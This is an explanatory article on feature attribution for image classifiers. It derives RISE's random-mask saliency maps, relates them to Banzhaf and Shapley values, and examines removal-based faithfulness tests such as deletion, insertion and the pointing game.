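# RISE saliency maps and the ROAR remove-and-retrain benchmark for feature attribution

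## What does it mean to attribute an output to input features, and why is it hard to check?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its importance to that output. When the input is an image, the features are usually its pixels. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) and ROAR (Remove and Retrain) both come from this field, and separate groups of researchers released them in June 2018.

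Consider a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its last layer computes one real number per class, the logit or class score. A function named softmax then converts the logits $S$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

An explanation can target a class's logit or its probability, and the probability can change even when the logit does not. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, so the cat probability is 67%. If covering part of the photograph lowers the dog logit to −1 and leaves the others unchanged, the cat probability rises to 84%. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images typical of a class because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

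An attribution method takes a model and an input and returns one number per input feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the result as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the output, relative to a reference input such as an all-black image. When the features are pixels, the vector can be displayed as an image called a saliency map, which many papers call a heatmap.

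Attributions can be positive or negative. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the features, feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ relative to an all-zero input, and a negative product means the feature lowered the score. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3 and the class "9". The gap at the upper left, where a 9 would close its loop, counts against that class, while the gap at the lower left counts for it. Many maps discard the sign. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, take absolute values, so a bright pixel in their maps shows that the score is sensitive to that pixel, but not in which direction.

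### The methods

The map of Simonyan and colleagues is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which measures how far a tiny change in each pixel would move the score. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. However, the gradient can understate a feature's contribution when the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the derivative at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the one feature that produced the whole output look almost irrelevant.

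Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplying by the distance covered:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F(z_t)\,dt, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i F$ is the derivative of the output $F$ with respect to feature $i$. The attributions then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and in the example the feature's attribution is the full 0.993.

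*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which alters the backward pass. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backprop discards the gradient at a ReLU unit if the gradient is negative or the unit was inactive in the forward pass, which makes the pictures sharper.

Three other methods make several copies of the image, add random noise to each, and compute a map for each noisy copy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages those maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across them, so neither can return a negative number. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) report in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that no paper had described SmoothGrad-Squared, although it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code.

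*Grad-CAM* (2016) works further inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a small grid showing where the network detects a pattern. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

LIME needs no gradients. It hides random subsets of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that more closely resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

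Every method above except LIME needs access to the model's internals, to backpropagate gradients or read a layer's activations. LIME and RISE need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so they also work on a model that someone else keeps behind an interface, but each explanation requires running the model many times.

### No answer key

A saliency map is hard to check because there is no correct map to compare it with, whereas a classifier's accuracy is easy to measure because every test photograph comes with a correct label. Hooker and colleagues point out that if researchers knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it.

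A classifier may legitimately use an object's surroundings, so one cannot check an attribution by having a person draw a box around the object and counting how much of the attribution falls inside it. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. Either the map is right because the network uses leaves as a cue for butterflies, or the method has misplaced the credit, and one cannot tell which from the picture alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of could separate faults in the method from faults in the model, or either of these from artefacts of altering the image.

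Integrated Gradients is derived from axioms that an attribution method should satisfy. One axiom requires that if the input and the reference differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, but the plain gradient does not. The axioms still don't settle which reference to use, and that choice can change the attributions. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is evaluated at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit if the reference is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second feature if the reference is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for the comparison they make. Methods often disagree in practice, partly because of differences like this. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between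 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

In special cases, researchers can create a known correct answer against which to test an attribution method. They plant an artificial shortcut in the training data, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks it near the top. This fairly tests whether the method finds planted shortcuts, but it is much less clear how well the results apply to ordinary photographs, which contain many intertwined cues.

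The goal is to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model actually uses. Plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person, is a different property and much easier to judge. Guided Backprop is the standard cautionary example. Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues found its maps look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. A crisp outline of a bird is plausible, but if an untrained network produces the same outline, it can hardly show what the trained network learned.

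A faithful map can also look wrong. Samek and colleagues observe that a map highlighting the whole of a handwritten 3 looks sensible but explains little, because most of those strokes also appear in an 8. The blank space at the left of the 3 is part of what distinguishes it, so a faithful map may highlight empty background. The difference between looking sensible and being faithful matters in medicine. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier. Most of the maps computed for a specific class marked the lesion in malignant cases, but the methods' faithfulness scores differed substantially.

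Those scores are themselves indirect, because nobody can observe a network's reasons and compare a map with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### The removal test and its flaw

The most influential proxy rests on a simple idea: if a region matters to the model, destroying it should hurt. Samek and colleagues turned this into a procedure in 2015. They divided each image into 9×9-pixel patches and sorted the patches by attribution, most relevant first. They then overwrote the patches one after another with random values, and after each step read the class score from the same, unchanged network. Their summary number is the average fall in score over $L$ steps,

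$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ patches have gone and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. A larger value means a better ranking. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections, stopped after 100 patches (15.7% of the image), repeated the random overwriting ten times, and compared every method with patches in random order.

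Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which members of the same group had devised, came first on all three collections. The plain gradient did badly, and on the SUN397 collection it scored below random order. Samek and colleagues argued that the gradients had little meaning on SUN397 images because the classifier had been trained on a different collection, and these images lay outside the range of its training data.

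Testing an attribution by removing pixels raises a similar worry. A standard image network takes a full grid of numbers, so a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, the channel's average colour, random noise or an estimate from neighbouring pixels. None of these simply marks the pixel as missing. A black pixel, for instance, could also be part of a black cat. Many attribution methods have the same problem because they also remove features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods that work by simulating removal, including LIME and RISE, and treat how features are removed as one of the three choices that define each method.

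The choice of replacement value can decide which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran a removal test on more than 15 methods with a range of replacement values, and the ranking changed from one value to the next. The paper also proves that this happens even for linear models. Integrated Gradients, RISE and two related methods get the best possible scores if zeros replace the removed pixels, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get them if the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead. Each test favors the methods that compute the quantity matching its change to the score, because setting a pixel to zero changes a linear score by $w_i x_i$, whereas adding noise changes it by $w_i$ times the noise, regardless of the pixel's original value.

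Poolpol and colleagues found a more obvious case of this problem. When they blacked out patches of the MRI scans, using a value outside the range of any real scan in their test set, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better) and random order scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished the methods from random order. Their network was a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so they could also make it skip patches instead of replacing their values. The best methods then scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

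The likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score in Samek and colleagues' test may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the damaged image. A fall in score therefore combines the effect of losing useful evidence with the effect of unfamiliar replacement pixels, and the curve cannot be used to separate them. Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the evidence was still in the images but the first network could not use it.

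Picard and colleagues found that the replacement values in common use involve a trade-off between removing information and keeping the images familiar, so switching from one to another doesn't solve the problem.

### Information about the class

Information theory gives a precise meaning to "the evidence that is left". The entropy $H(Y)$ of a class label $Y$ is the uncertainty about it, in bits; for two equally likely classes it is exactly one bit. The mutual information between the label and some pixels $X$ is the amount by which knowing the pixels reduces that uncertainty:

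$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose half of a set of pictures are cats and half are dogs, and one corner pixel is white in every cat picture and black in every dog picture. That pixel carries one bit about the class, and a classifier could reach 100% accuracy from it alone. If the pixel matches the class only 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits and the best achievable accuracy is 90%. If its colour is random, it carries no information and the best achievable accuracy is 50%. If a second pixel is an exact copy of one that always matches the class, the pair still carries only one bit about the class, so removing either pixel loses no information.

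More information about the class usually permits higher accuracy, because the remaining uncertainty limits how often any guess can be right. In the two-class example, if the pixels leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, no model can exceed 90% accuracy. But a pixel can carry information without raising accuracy. Suppose 80% of the pictures show cats, and a pixel divides the pictures into two equal halves, one all cats and the other 60% cats. The pixel carries about 0.24 bits, but the best guess is "cat" in both halves, so accuracy stays at 80%. A real network may also fail to learn a pattern in its data.

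RISE produces attributions by covering random parts of an image and recording how the class probability of a fixed model changes. ROAR tests an attribution method by removing the pixels that the method ranks highest, training a new model on what is left, and measuring how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues, who devised ROAR, applied it to gradient-based methods but not to RISE.

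## How does RISE turn random masks into a saliency map?

RISE runs the model on randomly masked copies of an image, then averages the masks, weighting each one by the output it produced. A pixel gets a high score if the output tended to be high when that pixel was visible. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the output is the probability of one class. In one example, a ResNet50 network gave a photograph of two birds 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". (This network scores each class separately, so the figures need not sum to 100%.) The RISE map for "person" shows that most of the evidence for the mistake came from the bird on the left.

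### From an average to a formula

Let $I$ be the image, $f$ the function that returns the class probability, and $M$ a random mask with a 1 at each pixel it keeps and a 0 at each pixel it covers. Multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel, written $I \odot M$, leaves the kept pixels alone and sets the others to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected output given that the mask keeps it:

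$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

If the masks multiply the raw image, setting a pixel to zero makes it black. But many networks take preprocessed images, from which the average colour of the training set has been subtracted, so setting a pixel to zero gives it that average colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking the preprocessed image implicitly sets the replacement value.

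The expectation can be written as a sum over every possible mask $m$, weighted by the mask's probability given that $\lambda$ is visible. For a mask that keeps $\lambda$, that conditional probability is $P[M=m]/P[M(\lambda)=1]$. For a mask that covers $\lambda$, it is zero. Since $m(\lambda)$ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, a single expression handles both:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M=m]$$

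The outputs $f(I \odot m)$ don't depend on which pixel is being scored, so one set of model runs serves every pixel, and the whole map is a sum of masks weighted by those outputs. The divisor $P[M(\lambda)=1]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$, the average mask value at pixel $\lambda$.

The sum has one term for each possible mask, which is far too many to compute. RISE therefore estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling: it draws $N$ masks at random and computes

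$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark that still uses this formula, explains that the divisor corrects for how often each pixel is left visible. If every pixel is equally likely to be kept, the divisor is the same everywhere and only scales the map. A classifier returns probabilities for all its classes at once, so the same $N$ runs can produce a separate map for each class.

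### A worked example

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and each mask keeps each region visible independently with probability 0.5. The model's output is 0.9 if A and B are both visible, 0.4 if A is visible and B is hidden, and 0.1 if A is hidden, regardless of whether C is visible.

When A is visible, B is visible half the time, so A's score is the average of 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.65. When B is visible, the output is 0.9 if A is also visible and 0.1 if it isn't, so B's score is 0.50. When C is visible, the output is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and 0.1 half the time, so C's score is 0.375.

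The ranking is sensible, but C scores 0.375 although the model ignores it. That number is simply the average output over all masks. To see why, let $p$ be the probability of keeping a region, $V$ the mean output when the region is visible, $H$ the mean output when it is hidden, and $\mu$ the mean over all masks. Then $\mu = pV + (1-p)H$, and subtracting this from $V$ gives

$$V = \mu + (1-p)(V - H)$$

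The RISE score $V$ equals the overall mean output plus a fixed fraction of the difference between the mean output with the region visible and with it hidden. For A, these two means are 0.65 and 0.10, so the difference is 0.55 and the score is 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.65. The difference is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for B and zero for C.

Since $\mu$ and $1-p$ are the same for every region, ranking regions by RISE score is the same as ranking them by $V - H$. A single score is harder to interpret. A region that lowers the output, such as a dog in a picture being scored for "cat", scores below $\mu$, but its score is still positive because it is an average of probabilities. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550, so no single threshold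 could separate helpful, harmful and irrelevant pixels in both.

Their remedy is to map $V - H$ directly, which they call debiasing. In the Monte Carlo formula it amounts to replacing the factor $M_i(\lambda)/p$ with

$$\frac{M_i(\lambda) - p}{p(1-p)}$$

so that masks hiding the pixel count against it. Irrelevant pixels then score zero on average, and the sign shows whether a pixel raises or lowers the output. The change needs no extra model runs. A maintained software version, xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack*, applies it by default, so two maps that both carry the name RISE may have different zero points.

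### The link to the Banzhaf value

The difference $V - H$ is much older than RISE and appears in cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide credit among players when any subset of them can produce a result. Here the players are image regions, and the result is the model's output when only the regions in the subset are visible. A player's Banzhaf value is the average change in the result when that player joins, with all subsets of the other players weighted equally.

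With independent masks and $p = 0.5$, every subset of regions is equally likely, so $V - H$ is exactly the Banzhaf value. Revealing A adds 0.3 to the output if B is hidden and 0.8 if B is visible, an average of 0.55. Revealing B adds 0.5 if A is visible and nothing if A is hidden, an average of 0.25. Covert and colleagues point out this connection, which played no part in RISE's design, and note that RISE averages the output over subsets that include a feature but ignores the subsets without it.

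*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) expresses the same thing as weights. With $d$ features, both methods give each subset containing the feature a weight of $1/2^{d-1}$. A subset without it gets $-1/2^{d-1}$ in the Banzhaf value and zero in RISE. If every masked output shifts by at most 0.01, a RISE score can therefore move by at most 0.01, while a Banzhaf value can move by up to 0.02. RISE's rankings are no more stable, however, because at $p = 0.5$ the gaps between regions are also half as large.

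For other keep probabilities, $V - H$ is a weighted Banzhaf index. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) defines this index for players who join independently with given probabilities. In the example, the difference is $0.3 + 0.5p$ for A and $0.5p$ for B. As $p$ approaches 0, these values approach 0.3 and 0, the effects of revealing only A or only B on a covered image. As $p$ approaches 1, they approach 0.8 and 0.5, the effects of hiding only A or only B in a complete image.

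RISE's scores therefore depend on the keep probability $p$, which can change how regions rank. Suppose one region always adds 0.2 to the output, while two others add 0.6 only if both are visible. Each of those two raises the output by $0.6p$ on average, so they rank below the first region when $p$ is less than 1/3 and above it when $p$ is greater. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list RISE among the methods whose main assumption is the distribution of altered inputs. A high keep probability also flattens the RISE map because it shrinks the factor $1-p$.

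### Making the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to keep or cover each pixel independently. First, slight changes to pixel values can change a network's output greatly, as they do in adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. Second, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would have $2^{224 \times 224}$ possible masks, a number with about 15,000 digits, and they argue that a larger set of possible masks requires more samples for a good estimate.

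They build each mask in three steps instead:

1. Draw a small grid of $h \times w$ cells, setting each cell independently to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, using bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells.
3. Cut out an area the size of the image, starting from a random position.

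The small grid makes each mask cover patches large enough to hide a recognisable part of an object. It also reduces the number of possible patterns to $2^{49}$ (about 560 trillion) for a 7 by 7 grid, before shifting. Interpolation makes the final map smooth and avoids sharp edges, which a network might respond to as if they were the outline of an object. Without the random shift, cell boundaries would always fall in the same places, so some pixels would always lie near the centre of a cell and others near a boundary, where the mask blends neighbouring cells.

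In the 2018 experiments, the grid was 7 by 7, the image was 224 by 224 pixels and the keep probability was 0.5. Each cell is nominally 32 pixels wide, so the enlarged mask measures 256 by 256 pixels and the shift is at most 32 pixels in each direction. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, settling on 4,000 for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. A single map therefore takes thousands of runs of the network, one for each mask.

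Interpolation changes the meaning of the score. The masks now contain values between 0 and 1, so many pixels are dimmed and not simply shown or hidden. The formula still works, but it no longer gives the average output "when the pixel is visible". It gives an average over all masks in which a mask counts more if it leaves the pixel brighter. Covert and colleagues set the interpolation aside when they describe RISE as the mean output with a feature included. For masks of either kind, the score can be written as

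$$S(\lambda) = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(f(I \odot M),\, M(\lambda)\right)}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

where the covariance measures how far the output and the brightness of the pixel rise and fall together.

An irrelevant pixel can also gain credit from an important neighbour, because neighbouring pixels have similar mask values. If C in the worked example were always covered and uncovered along with A, this version would give it A's score of 0.65. If a pixel's mask value were always halfway between those of A and C, and the outputs stayed the same, it would score 0.51. Debiasing does not solve this, because the pixel is associated with a higher output across the masks. RISE maps fade gradually around important objects partly because the masks do, so a soft halo is not evidence that the network uses the surroundings. A map made from cells 32 pixels wide also cannot reliably pick out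 details a few pixels across.

### Sampling error

Two RISE maps of the same image and model will differ slightly if they use different random masks. We can calculate this error exactly for region C, whose true score is 0.375.

With $p = 0.5$, each mask contributes twice the output to C's estimate if C is visible, and zero if it is hidden. The estimate is the average of these contributions. Their variance is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. The mean squared output is

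$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 0.25 \times 0.9^2 + 0.25 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.2475$$

Doubling the output multiplies its square by four, and C is visible half the time, so the mean squared contribution is 2 × 0.2475 = 0.495. The variance is therefore 0.495 − 0.375² = 0.354, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.595. Averaging over $N$ independent masks divides this by $\sqrt{N}$:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.595}{\sqrt{N}}$$

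That is 0.0094 at 4,000 masks and 0.0067 at 8,000. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

An error of 0.009 hardly matters here, since B's score is 0.125 higher than C's. It would matter for a region that raised the output by only 0.01 on average, because that region's true score would be just 0.005 higher than an irrelevant region's, about half the standard error at 4,000 masks.

Some of the error arises whatever the model, because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, while the actual number varies by chance. If a model returned 0.9 for every input, the true map would be flat, but the estimated map would be slightly speckled, with a standard error of 0.014 at 4,000 independent binary masks. Dividing by the actual number of masks that show the region would remove that speckle and reduce the error for C from 0.0094 to about 0.0073.

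The stronger reason for a coarse grid is that hiding one cell in 49 usually changes the output much more than hiding one pixel in 50,176, which usually changes it so little that the difference is easily lost in noise of a given size. The argument that a larger set of masks needs more samples is incomplete, because the number of possible masks does not appear in the error formula.

*GeoXplain* (2026) reports how $N$, the number of masks, affected the consistency of RISE maps in a small set of tests on weather-forecasting models. Maps made from independent sets of 32 masks had a mean correlation of about 0.06. With 1,024 masks per set, the correlation was about 0.68.

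### RISE among removal-based methods

The framework of Covert and colleagues describes a method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results for each feature. RISE sets features to zero, examines the prediction for a single input, and reports the mean output for each feature when that feature is included. Other methods blur features or fill them in with a generative model, and some examine the model's error instead of its prediction.

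The choices can be recombined freely. One could, for example, keep RISE's way of averaging but fill the covered areas with plausible image content. In a shorter account of the framework, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, group RISE with LIME for images and with occlusion, which hides one region at a time, because the three differ only in how they summarise. (LIME lets the user choose the replacement value, and zero is one option.) Applied to the example, the different summaries give:

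| Summary | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE: mean output when the region is visible | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.525 |
| Occlusion: loss from hiding only this region | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Gain from showing only this region | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| LIME with equal weights and no penalty | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |

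Occlusion needs only one run per region, plus one for the full image, while exact RISE scores and Shapley values need one for every subset of regions. But occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two identical road signs is enough for the network to recognise a street, hiding one doesn't change the output, so both score zero. RISE would give both signs credit, because some of its masks hide one sign while the other is visible.

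Covert and colleagues prove that if LIME weights every subset equally and does not penalize large coefficients, the coefficients of its linear model are the Banzhaf values. In the example, the best fit is −0.025, plus 0.55 if A is visible and 0.25 if B is visible. It predicts 0.775 for the complete image, where the true output is 0.9, and −0.025 when everything is hidden, which is impossible for a probability. No linear model can represent that B helps only when A is visible, but the fitted coefficients still give the correct average effects.

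In practice, LIME differs from this special case: its weights are unequal, it usually adds a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, and it hides superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not capture the right regions, and Hatakeyama and colleagues note that LIME's explanations can change with how an image is divided into them. RISE doesn't use superpixels, but it does impose a cell size.

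A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Shapley values always add up to the output for the full image minus the output with everything hidden, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The Banzhaf values have the same total in this example only because no more than two regions matter. If the output were 1 with all three regions visible and 0 otherwise, each region would have a Shapley value of one third but a Banzhaf value of one quarter, for a Banzhaf total of 0.75. Occlusion would give each region a score of 1, for a total of 3.

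Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries because it accounts for interactions and divides up the whole output, though they say the best choice may depend on the use. RISE scores cannot be read as shares of the output. In the three-region example they add up to 1.525, which is more than any probability can be, and dividing them by their total would still give C about a quarter of the credit. The constant added to every score does not matter when the goal is only to rank pixels, as in a removal test, because it leaves their order unchanged.

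### Colours and captions

Hatakeyama and colleagues extend RISE by covering parts of the image with several colours. For each colour, they subtract the mean output when a pixel is left uncovered from the mean output when it is covered in that colour. This gives one map per colour, showing where that colour would raise or lower the class probability. For a stop sign, the maps indicate that red near the edge contributes much more to the classification than the other colours.

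Petsiuk and colleagues also apply RISE to a model that writes image captions one word at a time. Such a model gives the probability of the next word $w_k$ given the image and the words so far:

$$f(I, s, w_k) = P\left[w_k \mid I, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}\right]$$

To explain a word in an image caption, RISE keeps the earlier words fixed, masks the image, and weights each mask by the probability the model assigns to that word. In the demonstration, the model captioned a street scene "A horse and carriage on a city street", and RISE produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". RISE can also explain words that aren't in the model's own caption, and a third map does this for "white" as the first word of a sentence.

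These maps are illustrations and do not measure how well the method works on captions. The constant in RISE scores also has to be interpreted carefully here, because the earlier words can make the next one likely whatever the image shows. After "A horse and", a captioning model might give "carriage" a fairly high probability even with the whole image covered. That probability would raise the score of every pixel, so only the differences between pixels could show which part of the image the word depends on.

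## How well does RISE work, and where does it fail?

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE mainly with two scores defined in the same paper. To compute each score, they alter an image step by step in the order that a saliency map ranks its pixels, record a fixed model's class probability after each step, and take the area under the resulting curve. In 2018, RISE beat Grad-CAM and LIME on both. Later researchers found that such scores depend heavily on how the test removes pixels, and RISE lost by wide margins in some of their comparisons.

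### Deletion and insertion scores

The deletion score starts from the complete image:

1. Record the model's probability for the class.
2. Set a fixed number of pixels to zero, taking the highest-ranked ones first, and record the probability again.
3. Repeat step 2 until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion score instead starts from a strongly blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, until the image is complete. A large area is good for this score. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

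In the three-region image from the previous section, the output is 0.9 with A and B visible, 0.4 with A but not B, and 0.1 without A. RISE ranks the regions A, B, C. Deleting them in that order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and an area of 0.23. A worse map that ranked them C, A, B would give 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and an area of 0.50. Insertion, starting from a fully covered image for simplicity, gives areas of 0.60 for the RISE order and 0.33 for the other.

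The deletion score is close to a restatement of the AOPC measure of Samek and colleagues, which is the starting score minus the average height of the curve. The main differences are that deletion replaces pixels with zeros instead of random values and continues until the whole image is gone.

Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image but replaced deleted pixels with a constant value. If insertion began from a plain canvas, the restored region would have a sharp outline that could itself act as evidence. In their example, the classifier takes an oval region for a balloon. Blurring removes most of the fine detail without creating such edges, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains.

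Apart from this difference in fill, the two scores are closely related. Wang and Wang (2024) prove in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* that inserting the most important features first is equivalent to deleting the least important features first. Both procedures produce the same images in opposite orders, so the areas are equal. In the example, deleting C, then B, then A gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, for an area of 0.60 again. Insertion therefore tests whether the top-ranked features are enough to support the prediction, while deletion tests whether the prediction holds without them.

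### The 2018 results

Petsiuk and colleagues computed both scores on the ImageNet validation images, explaining the class to which each network gave the highest probability. Sliding window is the occlusion method, which here moves a 64 by 64 pixel square 8 pixels at a time.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 insertion |
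|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column, ahead even of Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. Its smallest lead was on VGG16 deletion, where it beat LIME by 0.0034. The standard deviation of the RISE score over three runs was 0.0025, so this lead is weak evidence. On ResNet50, the lead over LIME was 0.0141 and the standard deviation was only 0.0005. These deviations measure how much the score changes with new random masks, but not how much the methods' results vary from image to image.

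The methods also used different amounts of computation. RISE ran ResNet50 on 8,000 masked images for each explanation, while LIME used 1,000 samples, the default in its code. A sliding window that stays inside the image has only 441 positions. Some of RISE's lead may come from the extra model runs, but the table cannot show how much.

The scores also can't be used to compare networks. Petsiuk and colleagues say that ResNet50 has better scores because it is the better classifier, but only its insertion scores are better. All four methods have lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG16. A less confident network would produce this pattern regardless of the quality of the maps, because its curve starts lower.

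### The pointing game

The third test in the 2018 paper, the pointing game, compares saliency maps with boxes that people drew around objects. It counts a hit if the map's highest point lies inside the object's box. The score is the share of hits, averaged over object categories.

On VGG16, RISE beat the best competitor 87.33% to 80.00% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and 50.71% to 49.60% on the more crowded MSCOCO photographs. On ResNet50, it lost to CAM (class activation mapping), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, 88.94% to 90.60% on VOC and 55.58% to 58.4% on MSCOCO. Another method that needs the network's internals, c-MWP, also beat RISE on ResNet50 in both collections. Petsiuk and colleagues took the competitors' figures from an earlier paper on the same networks. They point out that CAM works only on certain architectures, while RISE works on any.

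These results are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a classifier may legitimately use an object's surroundings. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a map that marks the road as evidence for a car may be correct, but the pointing game counts it as a miss. The game also ignores everything in the map except its highest point, and it is easy when objects are large. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023) sampled 5,000 ImageNet images and excluded 2,892 from the game because the object's box filled more than half the picture, so a random point would hit the box in most of them.

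### How independent is the deletion test?

RISE and the deletion test both cover parts of an image with a constant value and measure the class probability without retraining the network, so neither can distinguish lost evidence from unfamiliar input. If the output drops when a certain patch turns grey only because grey patches in that position are unlike anything in the training data, RISE will still mark the patch as important, and the deletion score will appear to confirm it. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models, with zeros as the fill, no ranking gets a better deletion score than RISE's.

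The insertion result partly answers this objection. The insertion test blurs images, whereas RISE covers parts of them, so the test resembles RISE less than deletion does, and RISE still led by a clear margin. Picard and colleagues also scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 with 11 different replacement values and found that the order of the methods changed far less for insertion than for deletion.

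Picard and colleagues then found a less welcome reason for the steadiness. At each step, they measured how unfamiliar the altered image was to the network, using the distance from the image's internal representation to the nearest representation in a reference set of ordinary images. About 80% of the insertion area came from images that were far from ordinary ones, while most of the deletion area came from images that were still fairly close. They conclude that insertion favours whichever method brings the network back to familiar input in the fewest steps, which is not the same as faithfulness.

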